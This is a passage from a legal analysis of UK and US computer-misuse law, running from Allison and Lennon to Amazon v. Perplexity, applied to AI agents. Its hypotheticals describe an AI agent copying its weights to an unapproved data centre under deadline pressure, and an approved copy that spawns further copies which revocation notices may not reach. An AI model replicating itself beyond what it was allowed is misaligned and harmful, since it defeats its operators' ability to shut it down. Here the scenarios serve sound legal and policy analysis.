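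The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, corrected this reading two years later in a case about credit card fraud. An American Express credit analyst in Florida could open customers' accounts on the company's computer system, but the company had authorized her to open only those it assigned to her. According to the US government, she opened other accounts and passed the details to Adeniyi Allison and other people, who used them to forge cards and take money from cash machines. The United States asked England to extradite Allison for conspiring with her.

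The Independent's *Re Allison; Regina v Bow Street Magistrates' Court, ex parte Allison* reported that in May 1998 the Divisional Court refused to free Allison. But the court also held that the analyst's own conduct was not a section 1 offense, so part of the American request failed. The House of Lords reversed that holding on 5 August 1999. SCL's *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates' Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999) said the ruling had major implications for computer misuse cases.

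Lord Hobhouse, who gave the leading speech, held that to control access means to "authorise and forbid" it. The analyst's ability to open an account therefore did not show that she was allowed to. She also needed permission for the particular data and the actual kind of access. He thought the lower court was wrong to ask whether she was working at a permitted level of the system. XpertHR's *Computer misuse* summarizes the result for employers as a rule that permission to open one piece of data is not permission to open others of the same kind.

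He also rejected the idea that the Act was only about hackers. The Law Commission, whose report led to the Act, had used "hacking" as a convenient name for all unauthorized access and had considered insiders as serious a problem as outsiders.

Lord Hobhouse did not say that Bignell and Parker should have been convicted. He explained the result by the role of the computer operators, whose job was to answer requests that police officers made in the proper form. The operators had stayed within their authority, so on this view nobody had obtained unauthorized access. This is not fully convincing, because section 1 applies to anyone who "causes a computer to perform any function", and the constables caused the searches by requesting them. Unlike the operators, they also knew that the requests had nothing to do with police work.

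### Consent to email in *Lennon*

The High Court's decision in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006) concerned unstated permission, whereas *Bignell* and *Allison* concerned employees whose permission came from their jobs. David Lennon was 16 when an insurance company, Domestic and General, dismissed him after three months. In January 2004 he downloaded a program called Avalanche, set it to "mail until stopped" and aimed it at the company. By one estimate in the judgment, the company's servers received about five million emails. Most appeared to come from the human resources manager, and each listed other employees to receive copies.

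Prosecutors charged Lennon under an earlier version of section 3, which covered unauthorized changes to a computer's contents. Each email added data to the servers, so the only dispute was about consent. His lawyer argued that because the servers existed to receive email, the company had consented to each message and therefore to all of them. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the charge.

The High Court sent the case back to the lower court. Mr Justice Jack accepted that anyone with a working email address impliedly consents to receive email, much as a householder consents to visitors walking up to the front door. But the householder's consent does not cover burglars or someone stuffing the letter box with rubbish. Jack suggested considering what the company would have said if Lennon had asked first. It would have welcomed a message about his dismissal but refused a flood of emails.

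The two judges put the limit of consent in slightly different places. Jack emphasized Lennon's purpose, which was to disrupt the company's system rather than communicate with anyone. Lord Justice Keene emphasized effect, and held that consent does not cover email that arrives so fast and in such volume that it will probably swamp the server. Lennon's conduct fell outside both limits, so the court did not have to choose between them.

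The choice between a limit based on purpose and Keene's test would matter for an AI agent. An agent might start thousands of copies of itself to finish an assignment without intending any disruption, just as Morris intended his worm to spread unnoticed. A limit based on purpose might not cover this, but Keene's test would apply as soon as the copies were likely to bring the machines down.

Lennon's lawyer also argued that a limit on quantity would be too uncertain for a criminal law, since nobody could say which was the first unauthorized email. Jack answered that the conduct had to be judged as a whole, because Lennon had started all the emails with a single action and had the same purpose from the first message. A court could treat an instruction that sets off a chain of copies in the same way. The current section 3 supports this, because Parliament has since defined an "act" to include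 a series of acts.

The High Court did not decide whether Lennon knew that the emails were unauthorized. Jack suggested that the trial judge consider what answer Lennon would have expected if he had asked for permission. Lennon later admitted the offense and received an electronic tag and a two-month curfew, according to *Teen wreaks email havoc*.

### Where British and American law part

UK and US law differ most clearly over limits that an owner sets in words alone. The American Express system let the analyst open the accounts, and only the company's assignments limited which ones she was allowed to open. She was in the position of the employee whose firm tells staff to stay out of an unlocked payroll folder. In *Van Buren*, the US Supreme Court left open whether ignoring such a limit makes access unauthorized, and the Third Circuit's reasoning in *Durenleau* favors the employee. The House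 of Lords had decided more than twenty years earlier that it does.

It is less settled whether a bad motive alone can make access unauthorized. The Lords did not need to decide this, because the analyst had no right to open the accounts she opened for any reason. If a police force consents to searches for police work only, a search for private reasons can reasonably count as a different kind of access. A defendant could reply that the search is the same whatever the reason for it, and that "kind" refers to the forms of access in section 17(2), such as copying or altering. *Lennon* favors the prosecutor because Jack limited the company's consent by purpose, but the definition he was interpreting did not use the word "kind".

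Van Buren would therefore probably have been guilty in England. He knew the rule, and because he typed the search himself, he could not have relied on Lord Hobhouse's explanation of *Bignell*.

| Facts | US law | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| A police officer uses his own login to search for private reasons | No offense (*Van Buren*) | Probably an offense |
| Officers have an operator run the private search | Probably no offense | No offense (*Bignell*) |
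| An employee opens accounts that the system makes available but her employer has not assigned to her | Left open | Offense (*Allison*) |
| An employee uses a colleague's login with her consent, against company rules | No offense on the facts of *Durenleau* | Probably an offense, unless the employer impliedly agreed |

The last row shows that implied consent can also help a defendant. The firm in *Durenleau* might well have agreed if the friend had asked to log in to save its license that afternoon. It would have been less likely to let her email a spreadsheet of passwords to a private address the next day.

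The British rule may criminalize trivial misuse of a computer, a result that American judges refused to accept. If purpose can limit consent, an employee who knows that work computers are only for work and does a sudoku on one may satisfy every part of section 1. The knowledge requirement does not protect people who knowingly break the rule. They depend on prosecutors to leave trivial cases alone, and Chief Judge Kozinski thought that nobody should have to depend on prosecutors in this way.

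### A fourth copy in another data center

Suppose a company tells an AI agent that it may keep three copies of itself in a data center in Manchester. The agent's credentials also work at a data center in Dublin where the company rents space. With a deadline approaching, the agent copies its weights to Dublin and starts a fourth copy there, without slowing or breaking anything. Assume, as before, that the law would judge the agent as it would an employee.

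In the United States, the agent would probably win because its credentials worked. In England, *Allison* rules out that argument, so the question is whether the company consented to this copy. The weights and the act of copying are the same as for the first three copies, and only the number of copies and the location have changed.

The destination of a copy is a fairly good basis for distinguishing kinds of access. Section 17(2) describes copying partly by where the program or data goes, and Lord Hobhouse required permission for the actual kind of access. The company also has an obvious reason to treat a building where its staff can shut the copies down differently from one where they may be unable to. The agent's lawyer could answer that Parliament wrote "any storage medium" and so put every destination in a single category. On that view, the agent had consent to copy and only copied to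 the wrong place.

A limit on the number of copies fits the rule less well, because a fourth copy in Manchester would be the same kind of thing as the third. A prosecutor could compare the fourth copy to the accounts American Express had not assigned to the analyst, but those accounts held other people's data, whereas the fourth copy would contain the same weights as the first three.

A simpler and better argument relies on what the company agreed to, without stretching the word "kind", which Parliament may have meant more narrowly. A person allowed to take three of a neighbor's apples has no permission to take a fourth, even though the apples are all alike. Likewise, the agent had consent for three copies and none for a fourth of any kind. The same reasoning covers place, since the company never agreed to a copy in Dublin.

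The rule still leaves the company's instruction open to dispute. "Three copies" could mean three at any one time or three in total. If two copies fail and the agent replaces them, it has made five but is running three. If the agent wrongly believes that an unresponsive copy has failed and starts a replacement, it has exceeded the limit without knowing it, so section 1 does not apply.

The agent's lawyer might also use Jack's test from *Lennon* to argue that the company, if asked, would have agreed to a fourth copy to meet the deadline. That test helps most when the owner has said nothing. Here the company had specified a number and a city, so a court could not easily infer consent to anything else. If the company had set no limits, the CMA would allow implied consent to copying, but a replication clause that requires "explicit" approval would not.

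Section 3 would not help the company, because the fourth copy impaired nothing and the agent had no reason to think it would. The section's definition of "unauthorised" does fit the case easily, since it requires consent to "the act" and does not mention kinds of access.

The Act covers the first escape, from Manchester to Dublin, more reliably than later ones. Section 1 applies if either the accused or the computer holding the program was in England at the time. The first escape meets this condition because the weights came from Manchester. If the Dublin copy then copied itself to a server in another country, neither computer would be in England. The offense would then usually require the person responsible to have been in England, or to be a UK national whose act was also a crime where it took place.

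### Motive and the missing defense for researchers

British judges have been less willing to consider a good motive than a bad one. In *R v Cuthbert* (2005), the court convicted a security consultant under section 1 who had tested a charity's donation website because he suspected it was fake. According to SCL's *Computer Misuse Prosecutions*, his lawyers asked the judge to consider why he had done it, but the judge kept to the strict wording of the Act.

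SCL compared this with the first ruling in *Lennon*, where the trial judge also kept to the wording and would not consider the teenager's obvious malice. Both judges thought that only Parliament could extend the law. As a result, Cuthbert was convicted although he meant no harm, and Lennon, who did mean harm, went free until the High Court intervened. The High Court's decision does not clearly help someone like Cuthbert, because a website owner who was asked in advance might refuse a stranger's security test, however well meant.

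Security researchers and companies have campaigned for a defense that would protect good-faith testing, but the Act still had none in late August 2026. Section 10 exempts conduct that other legislation authorizes or requires, and it preserves police powers of search and seizure. Under the same section, an owner's notice refusing access to investigators because they are investigators does not make their access unauthorized.

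Parliament could therefore protect researchers by adding a defense to the CMA or by authorizing certain tests in another law, since section 10 exempts conduct that other laws authorize. The second route would suit government inspectors who needed to copy a company's AI model against the company's wishes. It would suit independent researchers less well, because somebody would have to decide in advance which of them to authorize.

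The gap affects research on replication. A laboratory that tests whether its own model can copy itself needs no defense, since it controls access to the weights and the machines. An outsider who tries to make a company's agent copy itself, in order to warn the company, is in much the same position as Cuthbert. A researcher who publishes the test program also risks liability under section 3A if they believe that others are likely to use it for break-ins.

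The main argument against a defense is that intruders would claim to be researchers when caught. Parliament could meet much of that concern by protecting only people who take no more data than the test needs and promptly report what they find, since logs and emails can provide evidence of both. A defense would be harder to design for tests of self-copying software than for tests of ordinary website flaws, because a researcher who gets an agent to copy itself may not be able to find and delete every copy. The defense would therefore also have to require the researcher to contain the test before starting it.

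## Who can give permission and how it is withdrawn

In the UK, consent to access must come from someone entitled to control that access. The CFAA has no such rule, so American judges had to decide whose permission counts when an account holder and a computer's owner disagree, whether anyone needs permission to open a public web page, and what an owner must do to withdraw permission. Most of the answers come from three Ninth Circuit cases, which bind federal courts only in the western states.

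### Users who let a company in

In 2008 a start-up called Power Ventures ran Power.com, a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. Members added Facebook by giving Power their Facebook usernames and passwords. That December, Power offered $100 to each of the first 100 people who brought 100 friends to the site. When a member clicked a button labeled "Yes, I do!", Power used the member's Facebook account to promote the offer to friends. Facebook's system sent more than 60,000 promotional emails.

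The members had agreed to what Power was doing with their accounts, but Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter on 1 December and then blocked the IP address Power was connecting from. Power switched to other addresses and continued until late January.

Judge Susan Graber resolved the conflict in the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), better known as *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. She held that the members' permission was enough at first, because Power could reasonably have thought their permission covered Facebook's computers too. After Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, Power also needed Facebook's permission, which it did not have, so its further access was without authorization.

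Graber compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to fetch jewelry from a safe deposit box, arrives at the bank with a shotgun and is banned from the building. The borrower needs permission from both the friend, who controls the box, and the bank, which controls the premises. The shotgun makes the result seem fairer than the rule may be in practice, because any bank would eject an armed visitor, whereas Graber did not require Facebook to have a good reason for excluding Power. On her reasoning, a platform could shut out a service its users had chosen simply because the service was a rival.

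### A borrowed password

A week before the first *Power Ventures* opinion, a different panel of the same court ruled on David Nosal for the second time. *Nosal I* had ended the charges about colleagues who used their own logins while they worked at Korn/Ferry. *Nosal II* concerned three occasions in 2005, after two of those colleagues had left and the firm had canceled their logins and Nosal's. The two borrowed the password of Nosal's former assistant, who had stayed at the firm at his request, and searched a database of more than a million executives. One of them downloaded information on 2,400 people. A jury convicted Nosal, and the trial judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

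Writing for the Ninth Circuit, Judge Margaret McKeown upheld the computer crime convictions. The firm owned the computers and decided who could use them, so the assistant had no authority to readmit people the firm had shut out. Otherwise, McKeown argued, any employee could defeat a company's control of its system by giving a password to a competitor or a thief.

Judge Stephen Reinhardt, dissenting from the Ninth Circuit ruling, accepted the dictionary definition of authorization but pointed out that it does not identify who can give it. He thought either the owner or a legitimate account holder could. If a houseguest invites a man in, the man does not commit breaking and entering, even if the homeowner objects. Reinhardt also noted that the assistant could lawfully have run the same searches herself while the former colleagues directed her step by step.

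He was mainly concerned about ordinary password sharing, such as a husband giving his wife his bank password so that she can pay a bill, even though the bank forbids it. McKeown answered that the charge against Nosal required an intent to defraud, which the couple would lack. But the court in *Nosal I* had already rejected a similar reassurance, because subsection (a)(2) does not require fraud.

*Power Ventures* offers a better way to protect the couple. If an account holder's permission counts until the computer's owner shuts out a particular person, a general ban on password sharing does not make the wife a criminal. Nosal's colleagues are still guilty because Korn/Ferry had shut them out individually. Reinhardt pointed out that a wife who had recently closed her own account at the bank would be harder to distinguish from Nosal's colleagues. McKeown left open cases with a "less stark revocation"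 and a more sympathetic user. Kerr, in *Password-sharing case divides Ninth Circuit in Nosal II*, thought that the majority had reached the right result on the facts but that its analysis could have been more helpful.

### The AI AGENT Act

Both rulings let the owner overrule the user. The issue has returned with AI agents that shop or manage accounts for people, as in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), would limit the owner's power. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and its stated aims include promoting competition and making it cheaper for consumers to switch between online services.

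The *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026), released in June by the Office of Senator Mark Warner, would let a user's AI agent act on a large platform "on the same terms as a user". Under the bill's "right of delegation", described by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a user could appoint an agent to shop, post content and change account settings. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents to Amazon and Google* reported that the draft covered platforms with at least 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, argued that truly independent agents could act as a counterweight to the platforms.

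The bill would require agents' providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and agents to use a separate interface where platforms could impose privacy and security requirements. A platform could revoke an agent's access in appropriate cases, but it would have to report denials of access to the FTC, which could review them.

Facebook had offered Power something similar in 2008. It asked Power to register with Facebook Connect and accept its terms for developers, and Power resisted. Facebook could set whatever terms it liked, but under the bill the terms would have to be fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory, so a platform could not exclude an agent merely for competing with its own. In return, Power would have had to protect its users' data and follow their instructions.

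The bill therefore resolves the question in *Power Ventures* by making the user's permission enough in most cases, as long as the agent is registered and secure. It does not settle what happens when an agent misunderstands that permission. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user and who bears the loss if a properly authenticated agent acts without authorization. In late July the bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee.

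According to a summary of the June draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), an agent may not pass on a user's authority without the user's "express, specific, and revocable consent". An agent with permission to book a hotel could not hand the account to a second agent just because the first had a valid login. The rule would also apply when an agent starts a copy of itself if the law treated the copy as a separate agent, which the summary does not address.

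### Pages open to everyone

Power needed its members' passwords to reach their Facebook data, but the data analytics company hiQ Labs collected data from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without a password. Its automated programs copied names, job titles, work histories and skills. hiQ used this data to predict which employees were most likely to be recruited away, and sold the predictions to employers.

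LinkedIn staff had been attending hiQ's conferences since 2015 and had a chance to learn about its products. In May 2017, LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter warning that further access to its site would violate the CFAA. A month later, LinkedIn's chief executive spoke publicly about selling employers insights from the kind of data hiQ used. By then hiQ had sued. The trial judge ordered LinkedIn to withdraw the letter and stop blocking hiQ from public profiles while the case continued.

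The Ninth Circuit upheld that order in 2019, and again in April 2022 after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*. Berzon (2022), in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, divided computers into three groups: those open to everyone, those that require permission the user has, and those that require permission the user lacks. She thought "without authorization" probably applied only to the last group, and not to public pages, which have no "gate" in the sense used in *Van Buren*.

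She argued partly from the ordinary meaning of "authorization," which suggests that people are normally kept out unless someone admits them. If everyone may enter, refusing one visitor is a "ban" rather than a lack of authorization. She also relied on the law's history. None of the computers that the 1984 law protected were open to the public, and when Congress extended the law in 1996, a Senate committee explained that it wanted to protect private and confidential information.

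LinkedIn had a reasonable argument from the statute's text. In 1996 Congress added the word "nonpublic" to the government-computer offense but not to subsection (a)(2)(C), which suggests that (a)(2)(C) covers public machines too. Berzon replied that Congress had added the word to make clear that someone allowed to visit a government website could still be guilty of entering a nonpublic government computer. That explains why Congress added the word to one provision, but not why it left it out of the other. Her distinction between a ban and a lack of authorization also fits ordinary speech better than property law, under which a shop open to everyone can ban a customer, who then trespasses by returning.

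Her argument about the consequences was stronger. LinkedIn did not own the profiles and had made them available to everyone. If it could choose which visitors would be committing a federal crime, it could keep competitors away from information that its members had published. But the decision was provisional. The court held only that hiQ had raised serious questions, which was enough to keep the order in place because hiQ would probably have gone out of business without it.

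Berzon noted that website owners might still sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement or interference with their property. The law firm Proskauer considered the CFAA question about public websites settled in the Ninth Circuit, but advised companies that collect data from them to "tread carefully". LinkedIn's User Agreement, which hiQ had accepted, banned automated collection. The ban could not make visiting a public page a crime, but it could be enforced against hiQ as a contract. Later in 2022 the trial court ruled that hiQ had broken the agreement, and hiQ agreed to a judgment against it.

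### What counts as clear notice

Graber and McKeown judged a withdrawal of permission partly by how clearly it notified the person losing access. In *Power Ventures*, Graber thought that getting around an IP block would not by itself make access unauthorized, because a user might not notice the block or might assume it was aimed at a roommate who shared the address. A letter to a named company is much harder to misunderstand. Three days after Power received Facebook's letter, a Power executive conceded in an email that the company was engaged in four "prohibited activities". McKeown similarly relied on Nosal's "particularized notice", because the firm had canceled his login after a long negotiation over his departure.

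The table shows how these rulings would probably treat different attempts to withdraw permission. For public pages, the answers assume that Berzon's provisional view of the CFAA is right.

| What the owner does | System that requires a login | Public web page |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids the conduct in its terms of use | Not enough alone | Not enough, though a contract claim may remain |
| Blocks the person's IP address | Not enough alone | Probably not enough |
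| Sends the person a letter ending all access | Enough | Probably not enough |
| Cancels the person's login and makes that clear | Enough | Probably not enough |
| Relies on terms that end permission automatically after a breach | Left open | Probably not enough |

Graber acknowledged a tension in the last row. Breaking terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA, but ignoring an explicit withdrawal of permission does. A company might combine the two rules by writing terms under which any breach ends the user's permission. The Justice Department's 2022 policy bars only prosecutors from using that theory. If judges accepted it, website owners could regain the power that Judge Wu refused them in *Drew*.

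An owner can also be unclear about how much permission it is withdrawing. Facebook told Power to stop soliciting users' information, using its content and interacting with the site through automated scripts. Graber read this as ending all access, though a lawyer could argue that it only banned certain ways of using the site. The difference matters more since *Van Buren*, because under that decision using permitted access for a forbidden purpose does not make the access unauthorized. It is safer for an owner to end all access or close a particular part of the system.

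### Open and closed defaults

Visitors may read a public web page without asking, because the owner has published it. If Berzon is right, even a direct refusal does not make a visit unauthorized under the CFAA, and the owner has to put the page behind a general barrier such as a login. A replication clause reverses the default, so a copy is forbidden unless a human has approved it.

This changes who needs evidence. An owner who accuses a visitor of unauthorized access has to show that the page was closed. Under a replication clause, a developer would want a record of every approval, since a missing record could make a harmless copy look illegal. Keeping those records would be a heavy burden for cloud services. The argument for accepting it is that an owner who is late to forbid copying may face copies that can make more copies, which is more serious than losing some data by closing a web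 page late.

The web's default also had a basis in practice, because people publish pages for others to read. Replication clauses would impose a default on an activity that engineers already treat in different ways. Some developers publish a model's weights, and a person may then copy the files without asking, just as anyone could read a public LinkedIn profile. If the model copied the same files itself, a replication clause would require approval. The developer could reply that publishing the weights under a license to copy explicitly approved all copying. If that argument succeeded, the closed default would have little effect on models with published weights, which are the hardest to recall.

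Withdrawing permission should be easier when replication is banned by default, since withdrawal only restores the ban. But people with approval will keep relying on it until they learn it has ended, so a fair law would still need a notice rule like the one in *Power Ventures*. None of the replication clauses has one.

### An approved copy that starts others

Suppose a retailer runs an AI agent on servers rented from a cloud host. The model's developer has licensed the retailer to copy the weights for its own use. On Friday a manager approves one copy of the agent on another rented server, although the host's terms forbid software that copies itself. Over the weekend the approved copy starts four more copies, three on the same account and one on the retailer's account with a second cloud host. On Monday the manager sends the approved copy a message withdrawing the approval. Assume again that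 the law would judge each agent as it would an employee with the same credentials.

The copying requires permission to use the receiving machine and permission to duplicate the model, and different people control them.

| Permission | Who controls it | How it ends | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| To use the retailer's account | The retailer | Clear notice, or canceled credentials | Copies held outside the account |
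| To use the host's machines | The host | Clear notice, or a closed account | Copies on other companies' machines |
| To duplicate the model | The developer, and the retailer within its license | As the license provides | Every copy already made, unless the license requires deletion |

The retailer's approval and the host's general willingness to rent it servers probably made Friday's use of the machine authorized. The host's terms forbade the copy, but under *Power Ventures* a breach of terms alone does not make access unauthorized. The host could sue for breach of contract. To gain the protection of the CFAA, it would have to tell the retailer clearly that the retailer's access had ended. After that, the manager's approval would not authorize further use, just as the clicks of Power's members did not authorize Power's access after Facebook revoked permission.

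None of this affects permission to duplicate the model. The host can allow a program onto its disks without having any rights in the weights, and the developer can license copies without any rights over the host's servers. If the license had forbidden duplication, making the approved copy would have breached it even though access to the server was authorized. A thief who puts stolen weights on his own computer has permission to use the computer but not to duplicate the model.

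A clause that requires only "explicit human approval" leaves open whose approval counts. If a retailer's manager explicitly approved an AI system's first copy of itself, the retailer could claim to have complied even if both the host and the developer had refused. A law could require approval from all three, or give the decision to a regulator, but it would have to name whoever must approve.

The four later copies are easier to judge under a replication clause than under the CFAA. The manager approved only one copy, so the others lacked explicit approval and broke the clause as soon as they existed. The CFAA question is harder because the copies used valid credentials on the retailer's own accounts. *Nosal II* does not clearly make that unauthorized, because Korn/Ferry had revoked the access of the people who borrowed the password, and nobody had revoked these copies' access before Monday.

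Monday's message gives notice to the approved copy, but the other four may never receive it. A court that treated all five as one actor could count the message as notice to all of them. If it treated them as separate actors, the manager would have to notify each one, and might not know how many there were. Canceling the account's credentials would be more reliable, though the copy at the second host could continue if it used different ones. The message "make no more copies, but keep processing orders" would be even weaker than Monday's under the CFAA, because the agents would still have access to the same machines.

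Withdrawing permission works well against a visitor because the visitor has to keep coming back. After Facebook's letter, each further connection by Power was unauthorized, and Facebook could try to block it. But the letter did not retrieve or delete the data Power had already taken. According to Proskauer (2016, updated 2019), the trial court awarded Facebook almost $80,000 for the period after the letter, part of which covered the cost of negotiating with Power to stop voluntarily and destroy the data.

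A running copy is partly like a visitor because it needs continued access to a machine, but a stored copy does not. If the approved copy had also saved the weights on a disk that the retailer's supplier owned and had agreed to lend, Monday's message would not make the supplier's possession of them unauthorized access. Nor would it make Friday's approved copy unlawful retroactively. Graber found no violation before Facebook's letter and limited damages to the period after it.

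To remove the copies, the retailer would need the right to have them stopped and deleted, and a record of where each had gone. Facebook had only one company to negotiate with, and the data Power held could not spread by itself. The retailer might shut down all five running copies and still miss the weights on the supplier's disk. The supplier could later start the model on its own computer without needing anyone else's permission to use the machine. Whether that broke a replication clause would depend on whether "copy" includes running an existing file.

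## AI agents, the person responsible and the intent required

The examples so far have treated an AI agent like an employee with the same credentials. This made the rules on permission easier to compare, but courts do not have to accept the analogy. A prosecutor can charge an employee and try to prove what she knew, but nobody can charge a program, so a court has to identify the person who used it to enter the computer. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to do this for an AI agent.

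### The dispute over Comet

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Comet includes an optional AI agent, which the judges called the Assistant. A user can ask the Assistant to find something on Amazon, and it can log in to the user's account and place the order.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a distinctive user-agent string, the text that identifies a browser to a website. Such a string would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. Amazon put up another technical barrier on 19 August 2025. Its complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released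 a version of Comet that evaded the barrier. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October. In November it sued under subsection (a)(2) of the CFAA and a similar California statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

In the letter, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms let it collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for data security. Hiding the Assistant's identity made that risk harder for Amazon to manage. Amazon also complained that Comet gave customers worse service, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

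According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents that "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. Amazon may well have wanted to protect both its customers and its advertising. A mixed motive would not have hurt its case, because *Power Ventures* does not require a website owner to have a good reason for withdrawing permission. Amazon had sent the kind of letter that decided that case and had added a technical barrier. If authorization had been the only issue, Amazon would probably have won.

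### The injunction

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. She thought the question was close but found that Amazon was likely to succeed, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Customers had let the Assistant into their accounts, but Amazon had refused it access, and she treated that refusal as decisive. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, says she distinguished sharply between the user's consent and the platform's authorization.

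The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold on 17 March, the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). In April, EFF argued in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), joined by the browser maker Mozilla and three other organizations, that Perplexity could not be liable for unauthorized access because it had not accessed Amazon's computers. The appeals judges took the same approach, so they did not have to decide whose permission counted.

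### How the Assistant reaches Amazon

Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion for a panel of three. He relied on a description of how the Assistant works:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it, with the user's request, to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out what to do next and send an instruction back to the user's computer.
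4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, for example by clicking a button, and the browser contacts Amazon again.

All the traffic Amazon receives comes from the user's computer. Smith concluded that Perplexity "does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers", and he took "access" to mean entering a computer system.

Smith then considered whether Perplexity had entered by using the Assistant as a tool. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers actively directed the Assistant inside password-protected parts of the store. Smith answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to gaining entry, and that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

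The Assistant could not be the one accessing them either. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and Smith took that word to mean a person. However advanced the Assistant might be, he wrote, it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). He cited a definition of "whoever" that lists individuals, companies and other associations. It comes from the firearms chapter of the criminal code, but Congress's general definition for federal statutes would have led to the same result.

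Smith reasoned that *Power Ventures* did not decide the case because the judges there had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's servers and had focused on permission. Power had also caused messages to be sent on Facebook directly, while Perplexity's instructions went through the user's machine. Smith found a closer comparison in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 trial court case about a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant did more than that extension, but neither Perplexity's nor BrandTotal's own servers communicated with the website.

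| Product | What it did | Which computer contacted the website | Who accessed the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power.com | Promoted an offer through members' Facebook accounts | Power's | Power, by assumption |
| BrandTotal's extension | Collected data already sent to the user | The user's | Not BrandTotal |
| Perplexity's Assistant | Navigated the store on instructions from Perplexity's servers | The user's | The user |
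| An agent that runs entirely on its developer's servers | Browses or acts for a user | The developer's | Left open |

### Control and the data path

The definition of "whoever" excludes the Assistant but includes companies, so Perplexity could still be a defendant. A company can enter a computer only through its staff or its machines, so to clear Perplexity, the court also had to attribute the access to the user.

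Amazon's best argument was that Perplexity controlled how the purchase was made. A customer who types "buy more toothpaste" sets the goal, but Perplexity's servers determine every click. If a man in another city steers a drone through an open window, most people would say that he used the drone to enter the building, even if a neighbor had lent it to him and asked him to do it. Smith's approach makes more sense if Perplexity is like someone giving a shopper directions over the phone. The Assistant falls somewhere between the two, and the judges could have given more weight to how much it decided for itself.

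The law cannot decide who accessed a machine solely by which computer connected to it. The Morris worm spread mostly from one infected machine to another, so the computer that contacted each new victim usually belonged to someone other than Morris. Under that test, Morris would have accessed very few of the machines his worm entered. Nobody reads the CFAA that way, because the owners of the infected machines had not asked the worm to do anything. The ruling for Perplexity therefore depends on the user's request as well as the user's computer. Smith noted that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions (reproduced in *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

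Smith's treatment of the California claim is less persuasive. The CDAFA applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission "accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. He acknowledged that this was broader than the CFAA but thought it still focused on "the person accessing or causing the access", whom he took to be the user. But more than one person can cause an event. Each visit to a new page happened because a user made a request and because Perplexity's servers sent an instruction, so Perplexity arguably caused the access too.

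### Lenity and the risk to users

Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, which favors the accused and, as in *Brekka*, applied even though the lawsuit was civil. He thought Amazon's reading would be a "novel interpretation far afield" from the law's purpose of preventing hacking. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon illegally, its customers might also be criminals for helping it.

That is a serious concern, but under the ruling, those customers are the ones who accessed Amazon. The law professor Eric Goldman asked in a comment on McCarthy's post what this means for them. They are probably safe from the CFAA in most cases. A customer has permission to use her own account, and a term that forbids her to use an AI agent limits how she uses it. Under *Van Buren* and the Ninth Circuit's earlier cases, breaking such a term would not be enough to violate the CFAA. She would be at greater risk if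 Amazon closed her account and told her not to return, and she then sent an agent in through someone else's account.

Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access under contract law, through its terms of service for users. Goldman worried that websites might respond by adding more contractual barriers, so that people would risk liability unless they checked the terms of every site they visited. But he also recognized that Amazon had clearly refused Perplexity's agent, and he saw some merit in a law that respects a clear refusal.

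### Limits of the ruling and later steps

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction but did not finally decide the case. Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and limited the holding to access under the computer crime statutes on the facts before the court. Perplexity might still be liable in tort, for instance. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* says that the result might change if a company had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly.

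Smith also found that the other considerations favored Perplexity. Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm included the possibility that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. Smith considered this weak, and Amazon's security concerns did not persuade him. He wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". That is a reasonable point about a shopping agent, but it would carry less weight if the agent were copying itself onto strangers' computers.

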